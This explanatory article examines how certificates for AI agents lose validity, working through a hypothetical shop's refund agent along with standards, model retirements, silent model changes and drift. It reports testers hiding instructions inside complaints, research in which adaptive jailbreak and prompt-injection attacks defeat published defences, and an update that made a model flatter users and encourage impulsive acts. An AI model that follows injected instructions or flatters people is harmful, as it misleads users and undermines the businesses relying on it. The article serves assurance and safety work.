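# Expiry and revalidation of AI system certification

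## What does a certificate say about an AI system, and how can it expire?

In certification, an independent body examines a product, an organisation or a person against published requirements and states in writing that it met them. Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on the statement because they cannot run the tests themselves. In recent years certifiers have begun to cover AI systems, including agents, which pursue a task over several steps and act through tools such as a payment interface. Agents are awkward to certify because an owner may replace the underlying model, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to new tools a month after the test, and the certificate then describes an earlier version of the system. This raises the questions of how long a certificate should remain valid and what should end it early.

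### An agent that gives refunds

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle complaints in its web chat. The shop rents its model from a provider over the internet (a hosted model) and has built a harness around it. The harness is everything else that makes the model an agent: the written instructions, the memory of earlier conversations, the permissions, the control code and, in this case, three tools. The tools look up orders, issue refunds and hand conversations to an employee. The agent may refund up to €200 on its own, and larger refunds go to the employee.

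The shop hires an outside certifier, whose testers spend two weeks posing as customers. They plead, invent order numbers, insist that a manager has already approved €900, and hide instructions to the agent in the text of a complaint. They test in English, on one version of the model, identified by its date, with those three tools connected. They also read the control code that enforces the limit and a sample of the log that records each refund, and the agent passes.

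The certificate has four parts. Its claim is that the agent pays out no more than €200 without an employee's approval and refunds only orders that exist. Its scope is the versions, tools, uses and conditions the claim covers, which here are this model version, these three tools, English, and the shop's web chat. The evidence is the two weeks of attempted fraud, the code and the log. The issuer is the certifier, whose reputation is why people trust the other three parts.

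The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a certification scheme for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Part of the evidence concerns the agent's design: which tools it may call, what transaction limits apply and what the records of tool calls contain. The rest comes from an assessor who tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. The resulting report sets out the pass criteria, the findings, the repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The business decides whether that risk is acceptable, and AIUC states explicitly that the assessor does not.

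Certification under AIUC-1 is less simple than in the invented case. Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also discloses a commercial interest in more businesses buying third-party assurance.

The formal definitions are narrower than most buyers probably assume. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary, defines certification as a third party's attestation, and attestation as the issue of a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The statement therefore refers to a demonstration that took place on a particular date. The same entry adds that the assurance carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

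The procedure also relies on an unstated inference from the items tested to everything the certificate covers. A June 2025 draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), separates a test result, which applies only to the items tested, from the statement of conformity, which can cover the entire object. Most problems with old certificates arise from the inference between the two. For a batch of kettles, the inference is safe enough because the factory makes them alike. For the refund agent, it extends from two weeks of staged conversations to every conversation the agent will have with real customers, some of them months later.

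### Three things a certifier can examine

The shop could instead have sought a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which covers the organisation rather than the agent. Auditors would then have asked how the shop governs its AI, including who approves new tools, who reads the incident reports and whether anyone looks at the logs. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the auditors themselves. According to a summary by the standards distributor iTeh, it sets rules on their technical competence, impartiality and audit planning. A shop could pass such an audit and still run an agent that gives money away, since the auditors need not have tried to talk it into a refund.

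A certificate could also cover a single version of the model, independent of any shop that uses it. Many businesses could use the same result because they rent the same model. But it would provide little information about refunds, because the €200 limit is set in the harness. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under proper control. AIUC has a commercial interest in this view because it sells certificates for whole agents, but the argument is still sound.

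A certificate for the agent covers the model and harness together, in a named setting, and its scope must be detailed to be useful. According to AIUC's list, the scope may include model versions, instructions, information sources, memory, tools, credentials, other agents it delegates to, human approval points, limits on money and volume, and the production environment. If the scope lists only "the customer-service agent", a reader cannot tell whether the certificate covers the agent now answering the chat.

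What a certificate covers affects when it should expire, because some parts of an AI system and its provider change faster than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. It suggests a deep review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring for configuration and live behaviour. The file of a frozen model version never changes, so a certificate for it can stay accurate long after the provider has retired the model and nobody uses it.

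The word "certificate" has two other uses that are not meant here. Web browsers check digital certificates, which tie a name to a cryptographic key, to confirm who is at the other end of a connection. The refund agent might have one too, which would prove that a payment request came from the shop's agent but not that the request was sensible. People can also be certified. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, lists persons among the things a third party can certify, and the certification body PECB awards the title "PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor". That title includes the number of the management-system standard but belongs to an individual. Buyers may need to ask whether a supplier advertising "42001" and "certified" means that the company passed an audit or that an employee passed an exam.

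### How a certificate ends

The simplest way for a certificate to expire is by reaching a set date. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft describes a statement of conformity that is no longer valid after its expiration date, and the holder must repeat the assessment to get a new one. A certificate's validity period is the longest it may run before renewal. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, gives this period as twelve months for AIUC-1, with technical tests at least every three months.

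Some certification schemes don't set an expiry date. PSA Certified, which certifies the security of chips and connected devices, puts the evaluation date and the exact hardware and software versions on its certificates, but the certificates do not expire. PSA Certified's *Certificate Validity* candidly warns that confidence in a certificate will diminish over time, but it leaves the hardest part, judging by how much, to readers, who have the least information.

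PSA Certified does have triggers, which are events that call for a fresh review whatever the date. A developer who changes the design should work out whether the change could affect security and, if so, whether to renew. A developer who learns of a serious vulnerability should do the same review urgently. For the refund agent, the obvious trigger would be a switch to a new model version. A change that counts is usually called a material change, meaning one large enough that the old evidence may no longer support the claim. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large that is for advanced AI.

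The issuer can also suspend or withdraw a certificate. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, suspension temporarily restricts the issuer's statement and withdrawal revokes it. A suspension may cover only part of the scope, so the issuer could suspend certification of the refund tool and leave order look-up certified. A suspension doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the agent. The holder may have asked for it, or the issuer may have temporarily stopped doing that type of assessment.

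Under the newest proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, each certification would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system. When a material change breaks one of these conditions, the certificate's status drops automatically and stays down until someone has reviewed the change. An ordinary trigger, by contrast, leaves the certificate in force while people decide what to do. In the shop's case, software would compare the model version now answering customers with the version on the certificate and, if they differed, change the public entry from "valid" to "under review". Version numbers are easy to compare, but other changes are harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues note that an AI system's behaviour may change subtly or gradually, and the monitoring that would catch such changes still needs to be built.

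### A certificate tied to one specification

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, June 2025) proposes a certificate that change alone can end. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user operates the agent and makes the plans. At the next three levels, the user is first a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user only observes, with an emergency off-switch.

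An "autonomy certificate" would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given one technical specification (model, instructions, tools) and one operating environment. To get it, the developer would give a third party, such as a government agency, non-profit or company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to improve the agent or the case. The certificate would be stored in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

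The proposal by Feng and colleagues sets no expiry date for a certificate. If the specification or the environment changes, the certificate may no longer hold, and the developer repeats the procedure. Examples include moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, or giving it a new tool that can alter a database, which widens the range of situations in which it should seek approval. The earlier approval could speed up the review of minor updates.

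The refund agent doesn't quite fit this scheme. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer, but the person whose approval protects the money is an employee. The larger difficulty is that the developer has to start the renewal, so someone at the shop has to know that the specification has changed. A shop that rents its model may find out late.

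### Renewal, and what decays

People often confuse three terms for keeping a certificate valid. Revalidation means checking again, with new evidence, whether the certified claim still holds. For example, the testers try again to extract €900, this time from the new model version. Recertification is the formal renewal that follows, which produces a new certificate with a new date and version number. A surveillance audit is a lighter check between full certifications, perhaps of a sample of the quarter's refunds. ISO/IEC defines surveillance more broadly, as the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep a statement valid, and the 2025 draft allows it to be continuous and automated.

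Revalidation and recertification are separate terms because either can happen without the other. The shop may rerun the tests without telling the certifier. A certifier may also extend the certificate by a year on the old evidence, which gives its readers no new information.

"Certification decay" has no settled technical definition. Here it means that, after testing, a certificate becomes less informative about the system now in use. The nearest academic term comes from the title of *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and researchers about how changing AI systems undermine assessment. It found that systems change by accident, through updates and by design, and that an assessment can lose its validity even when the system hasn't changed. The interviews ended in November 2022 and dealt largely with systems that learn or retrain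 on new data, so applying the findings to today's agents requires some care.

Decay in this sense is a loss of information, which is easily mistaken for a fault in the agent. Suppose that 70% of agents like the shop's respect their refund limit, and that a good certificate raises a reader's confidence in this one to 96%. The provider then replaces the model. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the old tests still apply, and otherwise falls back on the general rate, their confidence drops to 83%, the average of 96% and 70%. This drop doesn't imply that the new model is worse. It may be much harder to fool than the old one, which would make the shop's agent safer even though the certificate now supports less confidence in it.

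A system can also get worse in ways its certificate doesn't cover. For example, the agent might become curt with customers after an update to its instructions, when the certificate only made a claim about refunds. The update weakens that claim only to the extent that the new instructions might also affect refunds.

Brecker and colleagues report that assessors lack the means to distinguish desired from undesired changes while a system is running, and that fear of undesired changes is a main reason organisations don't train their systems on new data. They warn that a system kept from learning to avoid the cost of reassessment gets worse as conditions change. Its owner could still truthfully report that the system had not changed since the test.

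## What changes inside an agent after it is certified?

The refund agent's certificate names one model version and three tools, and the testers read one copy of the control code. A year later, much of that will probably be out of date. The shop will have changed some parts and the model provider others, sometimes without telling anyone.

Researchers have paid little attention to what changes inside an agent after certification. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and other autonomous systems by main topic. Change over time came last of five topics, with 14 papers (5.3%), compared with 105 on how agents behave when tested. Its share seems to be shrinking, from 7 of the 53 papers published before 2025 to 7 of the 209 published since. One reviewer chose the papers, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but a second reviewer,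 independently labelling the same papers, put only 10 under change over time. The count excludes studies of models that answer single questions, though those studies supply much of the best evidence on what a new model version changes.

### When the provider retires a model

The company that hosts a model decides when to switch it off. Anthropic, one of the largest providers, released fifteen versions of its Claude models in the twelve months to 5 December 2026, according to endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks software support periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight retirements in the same period. A shop that always moved to the newest Opus model would have changed models five times.

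Suppose a certifier had issued a one-year certificate on 6 December 2025. Of the ten model versions Anthropic offered that day, eight stopped working before the certificate would have expired. Excluding the two that Anthropic had already marked for retirement, the figure is six of eight. One of those six, Sonnet 4.5, was less than ten weeks old on the day of issue and stopped working on 30 November 2026, a few days before the expiry date.

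Anthropic gives the models it now fully supports an earliest retirement date one year after release. A twelve-month certificate fits within that year only if the certifier issues it on launch day, which leaves no time for a two-week test with staged fraud. Other providers may keep models available for longer. OpenAI plans to shut down the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later.

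The shop would normally know in advance that its model was being retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and emails customers who use the model through Anthropic's own interface. After the retirement date, every request to the model fails. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster retirement. Even so, the people who need the notice can miss it. Some cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic advises cloud customers to check which dates apply and not to rely on an email. If the shop had bought its agent ready-made, the email would presumably go to the seller.

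Even a customer that reads the provider's email about a new release may not treat the release as a change to its own system. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling risk in agents, points out that the release happens outside the customer's organisation, so the customer's usual change procedures don't catch it.

A forced move to a replacement model can also remove settings. Many developers used to lower a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to get more consistent answers. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and even under earlier versions its newer models reject any value but the default. If the testers had certified the refund agent at a low temperature, the shop could not use that setting on the replacement model.

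### When the model changes under the same name

Providers sell dated versions of a model so that customers can count on it staying the same, but customers have had no practical way to check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to do this. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each candidate a probability, which some providers disclose. The team sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 hosted models at ten providers, and tracked how the probabilities for the first token of each model's reply changed over time.

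The test detected 37 likely changes, on 29 of the 189 services. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so the result is much weaker evidence about the closed models that most large providers sell. Only 23% of the services reachable through one popular gateway disclosed probabilities at all. The test is also sensitive enough to have detected a single step of extra training in the laboratory, so some of the 37 changes may have made no difference to any customer. Still, the result shows that a model's name on a certificate is weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

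In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a way to detect model changes in services that hide token probabilities. They look for prompts where the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model then visibly changes which token it outputs. They tried the method on 131 services covering 78 models. It only works if customers can lower the temperature, a setting Anthropic has withdrawn on its newer models.

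Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a change either. The same paper describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer could not have detected them by comparing version numbers.

A single failed test is poor evidence of such a change, though. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of several Claude versions, in which a database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could explain the failure just as well, because the same model often answers the same request differently.

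### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

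Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, which generally looked good, and gave the model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that decided the launch measured flattery, although OpenAI was researching related problems. The company weighed the good results against its testers' unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

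OpenAI initially attributed the harm to the combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI's account of the change to ChatGPT doesn't show that businesses renting a date-stamped version of GPT-4o received it. A similar change in the refund agent's model would still matter. The €200 limit is in the control code, so it would hold however eager to please the model became. But the model has more influence over whether the agent refunds an order that a pleading customer has only described. A certifier who reran only the old tests could miss a change in that behavior for the same reason that OpenAI did.

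### What a new version does to old behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It is the best-known study of changes between versions, and although it is now mostly of historical interest, the dispute about it is directly relevant to what a certificate should claim. For the paper's first release, the researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

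The 500 numbers in the original test were all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4's March version nearly always answered "prime", that its June version nearly always answered "not prime", and that neither usually did the arithmetic. They interpreted this as a switch from one guess to another, which meant that the test had measured a change in behavior and gave no evidence of lost ability.

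Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it classified about 99% of the numbers as composite. The March score is well above chance. If accuracy on the primes stayed at 97.6%, accuracy on the non-primes was about 70%. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random, so half or more were even, while Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30 from theirs. The March version could apparently identify easy non-primes and guessed on the hard ones. By June, GPT-4 had stopped showing its working, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

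The difference between habit and ability matters less to a certifier than it did in the public argument, because a certificate for the refund agent describes what the agent does. If a new version can check order numbers but has lost the habit of doing so, that description is false. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conceded that a change in behaviour can break a product even when the ability remains.

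In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 public test questions fifty times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. When they shuffled the version labels, the procedure found no false changes. With the real labels, between 4.4% and 15% of the questions in each test got reliably worse with each upgrade, even when the average score improved. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, while 8.3% of its questions got reliably worse.

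After the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on that test fell by 3.9 points. When the scoring ignored small differences in format, it fell by 0.04 points. A customer reading the chat wouldn't notice these differences, but control code that expects a refund amount in an exact format might reject one written differently.

Xu and Wu tested single questions without tools. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested agents. They gave 24 models the same harness, with 26 tools for handling email, calendars, customer records and similar office work, and set each of them 690 tasks. They also counted harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 series are uneven:

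| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% |

On these tasks, a business that replaced GPT-5 with any of the next three models in the table would have had a less capable and more harmful agent, though waiting for GPT-5.5 would have given it a much better one. Differences in how much reasoning each model was allowed, which Styles and Miller don't report, may account for part of the dip. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, which could inflate the later gains but can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. The long-run trend is still strongly upward. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of tasks and caused harm in 1.9%.

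How much an upgrade breaks also depends on the instructions the model is given. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with version 3.5, 4.8% of the earlier correct judgements became wrong under one prompt and 11.5% under another. The shop can therefore learn little about its own agent from another customer's results, even if both agents switch between the same two models. Moving to an older model can also cause errors. A switch from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3, which a business might make to save money, lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

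If the shop could predict which cases an update will break, it could retest only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined whether measures such as the new model's confidence in its answer could predict these cases across six updates and six tests. Some measures worked on some kinds of task, but none worked on all of them.

### Fine-tuning

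Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as the shop's own past conversations. The shop would know about this change because it ordered it, but it might misjudge how much else the change affects. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning in one domain can change a model's answers in others. For example, fine-tuning the shop's agent to sound warmer could also change how it handles refunds.

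A fine-tuned model also retires when its base model does. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers cannot start new training runs. A customer whose base model retires after that date cannot simply repeat the training on its successor. The customer will have to reproduce the old behaviour another way, probably with longer instructions, and the certificate's evidence will then describe an agent built differently from the one in use.

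### Instructions and the documents an agent reads

Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to change, since anyone with access can edit them in a minute, and the owner may not know who did. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third, as Chauvin and colleagues recount.

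Most edits are more innocent. Someone adds a rule to stop a failure from happening again. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed this process for six weeks in files on his job search, language study and household administration, which three AI coding agents edited daily. His rules for the agents grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in eighteen days, and were 15,122 words long at the end of the six weeks, after a round of cutting. A certifier who had read the rules on the first day would have seen less than a third of the final text.

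He also logged 118 failures by the agents. The largest group, 48, involved out-of-date documents, although he found 35 of those on a single day when he went looking for them. The refund agent could fail in the same way. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30 and updates the website but not the copy that the agent consults, the agent will refuse refunds that customers are due. A comparison of versions would show no difference, because nobody has changed the agent.

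Asking another AI model to find the stale statements helped only partly. The best of three Claude models found about half of the 47 known ones on Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's list in a single run, and nine runs across all three models combined still missed 12. The models did well when one current document contradicted another, but badly when only the file history showed that something had changed.

Rules added to correct an older model's failures may be unnecessary for a newer one. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated five tasks that had previously gone wrong, with the files restored to their state just before each fix. It attempted each task three times without the fix and three times with it, and finished four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure never happened, even without the fix. For example, the agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry reversed, which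 led to a rule to check the latest entry first. Sonnet 5.5 checked it every time, with or without the rule. The fourth failure, stale counts in the documentation, returned in all three runs without the automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

Three runs per condition can't show that a failure has gone for good, and the original incidents involved different models, so a better model may not be the whole explanation. Two of the three tests were also weak. In one, a written ban remained after the automatic check was removed, and in the other the agent never came near the dangerous command the safeguard was meant to block. The case is still useful alongside the studies of regressions because it points to the opposite change. A certificate can also go out of date because the agent no longer has a problem it once had, and some of the precautions the certificate lists may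 no longer do anything. Owners rarely find out, since nothing prompts them to test a rule again once the failure behind it has stopped.

### Tools and permissions

The shop would normally know if it gave the agent a fourth tool or raised the refund limit. It could more easily overlook a change in how an existing tool works. In the office tests by Styles and Miller, search tools returned at most five results. When exactly five came back, models sometimes assumed they had seen everything and acted on incomplete information. Some tasks were impossible until the researchers raised the limit on one search tool to 200. If the company behind the shop's order system introduced a similar limit, the agent might fail to find a genuine order or overlook an earlier refund. The certificate's list of three tools would still be accurate because the tool would keep its name.

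Safeguards can also change behaviour in unexpected ways. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a background program to stop agents from working on out-of-date copies of files. The program saved and reapplied edits while agents were still working, and some of its 197 interventions caused conflicts. His filter for dangerous commands also missed one when an extra option came before the forbidden word. A certifier who checked only that the filter existed would not have found this flaw.

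Providers can also force changes to the harness. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for Agent Builder, its service for assembling agents, and for its storage of customers' prompts. Customers who relied on either had to move their agents or prompts elsewhere, even if they kept the same model.

The available studies do not measure well how often businesses change their agents' tools, or how often those changes break something a tester had checked. Most of the evidence on tools is single cases like these.

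### Memory and agents that revise themselves

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and some rewrite their own instructions or code. The owner of such an agent has approved how it changes, but has not seen each change. If the refund agent noted that a certain kind of complaint usually ends in a refund, it might begin to grant those refunds sooner, even though its model, tools and written instructions had not changed since the test.

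Learning of this kind can make a large difference. *GDPevo* (2026) tests agents that learn from business tasks and then face new ones. In one group of tasks, on planning and tracking engineering work, GPT-5.5 scored 51% without learning and 53%, 66% or 80% with it, depending on the method. With the best method it also made about 16 tool calls per task, down from about 30. The group had only five test tasks, so the percentages are rough. Although all the scores improved, an agent that takes half as many steps is behaving differently from the one the certifier tested, and some of the steps it now skips may be checks.

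An agent can also go through many versions. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote an agent that competes in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, using feedback from earlier rounds. The paper charts the agent's rating over 725 iterations, and by the end the agent ranked first in the competition. The finished agent makes each decision on a local machine within a millisecond, so it is presumably mostly ordinary code that GPT-5.5 wrote.

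That design would make a certifier's job easier because the agent stayed fixed during each game and the researchers kept a history of its revisions. They could therefore tell which version had played which game. If an agent revised itself in the middle of a conversation and kept no such history, its owner could not tell which version had paid out a given refund.

### Long conversations

An agent may also behave differently late in a long session, even if none of its parts have changed. The model's input at each step includes everything said so far, and early instructions may have less effect as that input grows.

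*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates 847 workflows in which several agents divide up a job. It scores their stability on an index of twelve measures, such as how consistently they choose tools and how often a person has to step in. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Agents that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed human help about three times as often.

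Rath describes these figures as projections. They follow from the model's assumptions and aren't failure rates of real agents. Some of the paper's interpretation is also loose. It calls one group of measures the fastest to decline, at 46%, and another the most resilient, at 45%. Observations of real systems could show how large the effect is, but they are scarce. None of the 47 papers on multi-agent systems that Mirto and colleagues reviewed contributed a method for detecting such drift after deployment.

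The refund agent is less exposed than the systems Rath has in mind, because most complaints end after a few messages and each customer starts a new conversation. But a determined fraudster could keep one going for hours. If the testers' longest attempt ran to thirty messages, they have no evidence about how the agent behaves at message three hundred, and limiting conversations to thirty messages would keep it within the range they tested.

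## How can a certificate go stale when the agent has not changed?

Suppose the shop keeps its refund agent exactly as it was when tested. The provider keeps the model available, nobody edits the instructions, and the three tools work as before. A year later, the agent still matches everything listed on the certificate. But a reader may learn much less from the certificate than they could have a year earlier, because the people writing to the agent have changed and testers have learned more about how such agents fail.

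### Different complaints and different right answers

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 complaints a month. Of these, 800 are simple, such as a parcel that never arrived, and the agent decides 98% of them correctly. The other 200 are disputes over used or damaged goods, and it decides 80% of those correctly. In total, it makes 944 correct decisions a month. Then the shop starts selling furniture, and disputes rise to 600 of the 1,000. The agent is as good as before at each kind of complaint, but it now makes only 872 correct decisions. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same.

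The right answers can also change, which is called concept drift. Suppose 50 of the simple complaints in the original mix were about parcels left with a neighbour. The shop's policy was to refuse refunds for these, and the agent refused 49 of them. A new consumer law then entitles these customers to refunds. The 49 refusals become errors and the one mistaken refund becomes correct, so the number of correct answers falls from 944 to 896. The complaints themselves look the same, so a shop that monitored only its incoming messages would miss the change.

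A certificate stating that 94% of the agent's decisions are correct would be false in both cases. The shop's own certificate, which covers the €200 limit and refunds for orders that don't exist, would remain true in both, although with furniture, many more cases would go to the employee than the testers saw.

Many businesses monitor changes in their inputs because they don't have up-to-date correct answers to check against. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that measures of input change correlate only weakly with loss of performance. The furniture example suggests why, since a shift of the same size towards simple complaints would have triggered the same alarm but improved the results.

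Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how predictive models age. They trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering hospital delays, flight delays, share prices and weather, then compared each model's error on later data with its error when new. Although they chose datasets without abrupt changes, performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models stayed accurate for years, and others failed suddenly after a long period of good performance. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year while a simpler model stayed accurate, so nobody could have set a sensible validity period from the data alone.

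These were small models that each forecast a single number. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade, and it is an even weaker guide to language models.

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide, drawing on 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The score's positive predictive value fell, meaning a smaller share of the veterans it flagged went on to have the predicted outcome. *From model failure to system harm* reports that false positives also rose over time. Many things change at once in a live health service, so it is hard to attribute a fall like this to changes in the patients alone.

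Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, had more control because they worked with past records. They trained a model on two years of emergency visits to an Australian hospital, froze it, and ran it on the following six years. The model still ranked patients well by their chance of admission, scoring 0.860 on the training years and averaging 0.875 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But the error in its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need grew from 0.04 to 7.42 beds a day.

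The 0.04 is optimistic because it comes from the same data the model learned from. Models that the team retrained every three or six months are a fairer comparison, and they missed by 4 to 4.5 beds, about three fewer than the frozen model. A certificate for how well the model ranks patients would have stayed valid for all six years, but one for its bed numbers would not. The frozen and retrained models performed similarly in 2018, so a check after twelve months would have found little wrong. The gap was widest in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic had changed who came to hospital.

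For language models, the best evidence concerns changes in what people type. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024 by date into twelve periods, which they call months. They trained small models on older or newer requests and had GPT-4o judge which gave better answers. In one comparison, a model trained on requests up to month 3 and another trained on requests up to month 7 both answered requests from month 7. The model trained only on older requests lost 53% of the time, won about 30% and tied the rest.

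This shows that newer training data helped, but it doesn't show that the older model's answers got worse. The models were also far smaller than the one the shop rents, and a large model that has seen almost every kind of request is probably affected less. Certifiers may find the result about different kinds of user more useful. Models trained on one group of users, such as early adopters who wrote rarely, lost an average of 88% of comparisons to models trained on the group being served. If that pattern carries over to the shop, an advertising campaign that brings in new customers could make its certificate out of date faster than several quiet months would.

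Customers' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs in which neither model had changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Voters kept getting harsher during 2024, but their preference for the stronger model in a pair showed no trend that year.

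A certificate saying that customers find the agent's answers acceptable could become false even if every answer stayed the same. Falling customer ratings therefore don't prove that the provider has secretly changed the model.

### Attackers who have had time to study the agent

Fraudsters change their behaviour on purpose. Once the agent is live, they can see which stories it accepts, try again after a failure and tell others what worked. They can keep doing this for longer than the two weeks the certifier's testers had.

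Researchers have repeatedly measured the difference between attackers who use a fixed list of known tricks and attackers who adapt to the defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and others to stop prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads. Developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

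*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one small open model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across several defences, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 points. The gap evidently depends on the model, the defence and the attacker's effort.

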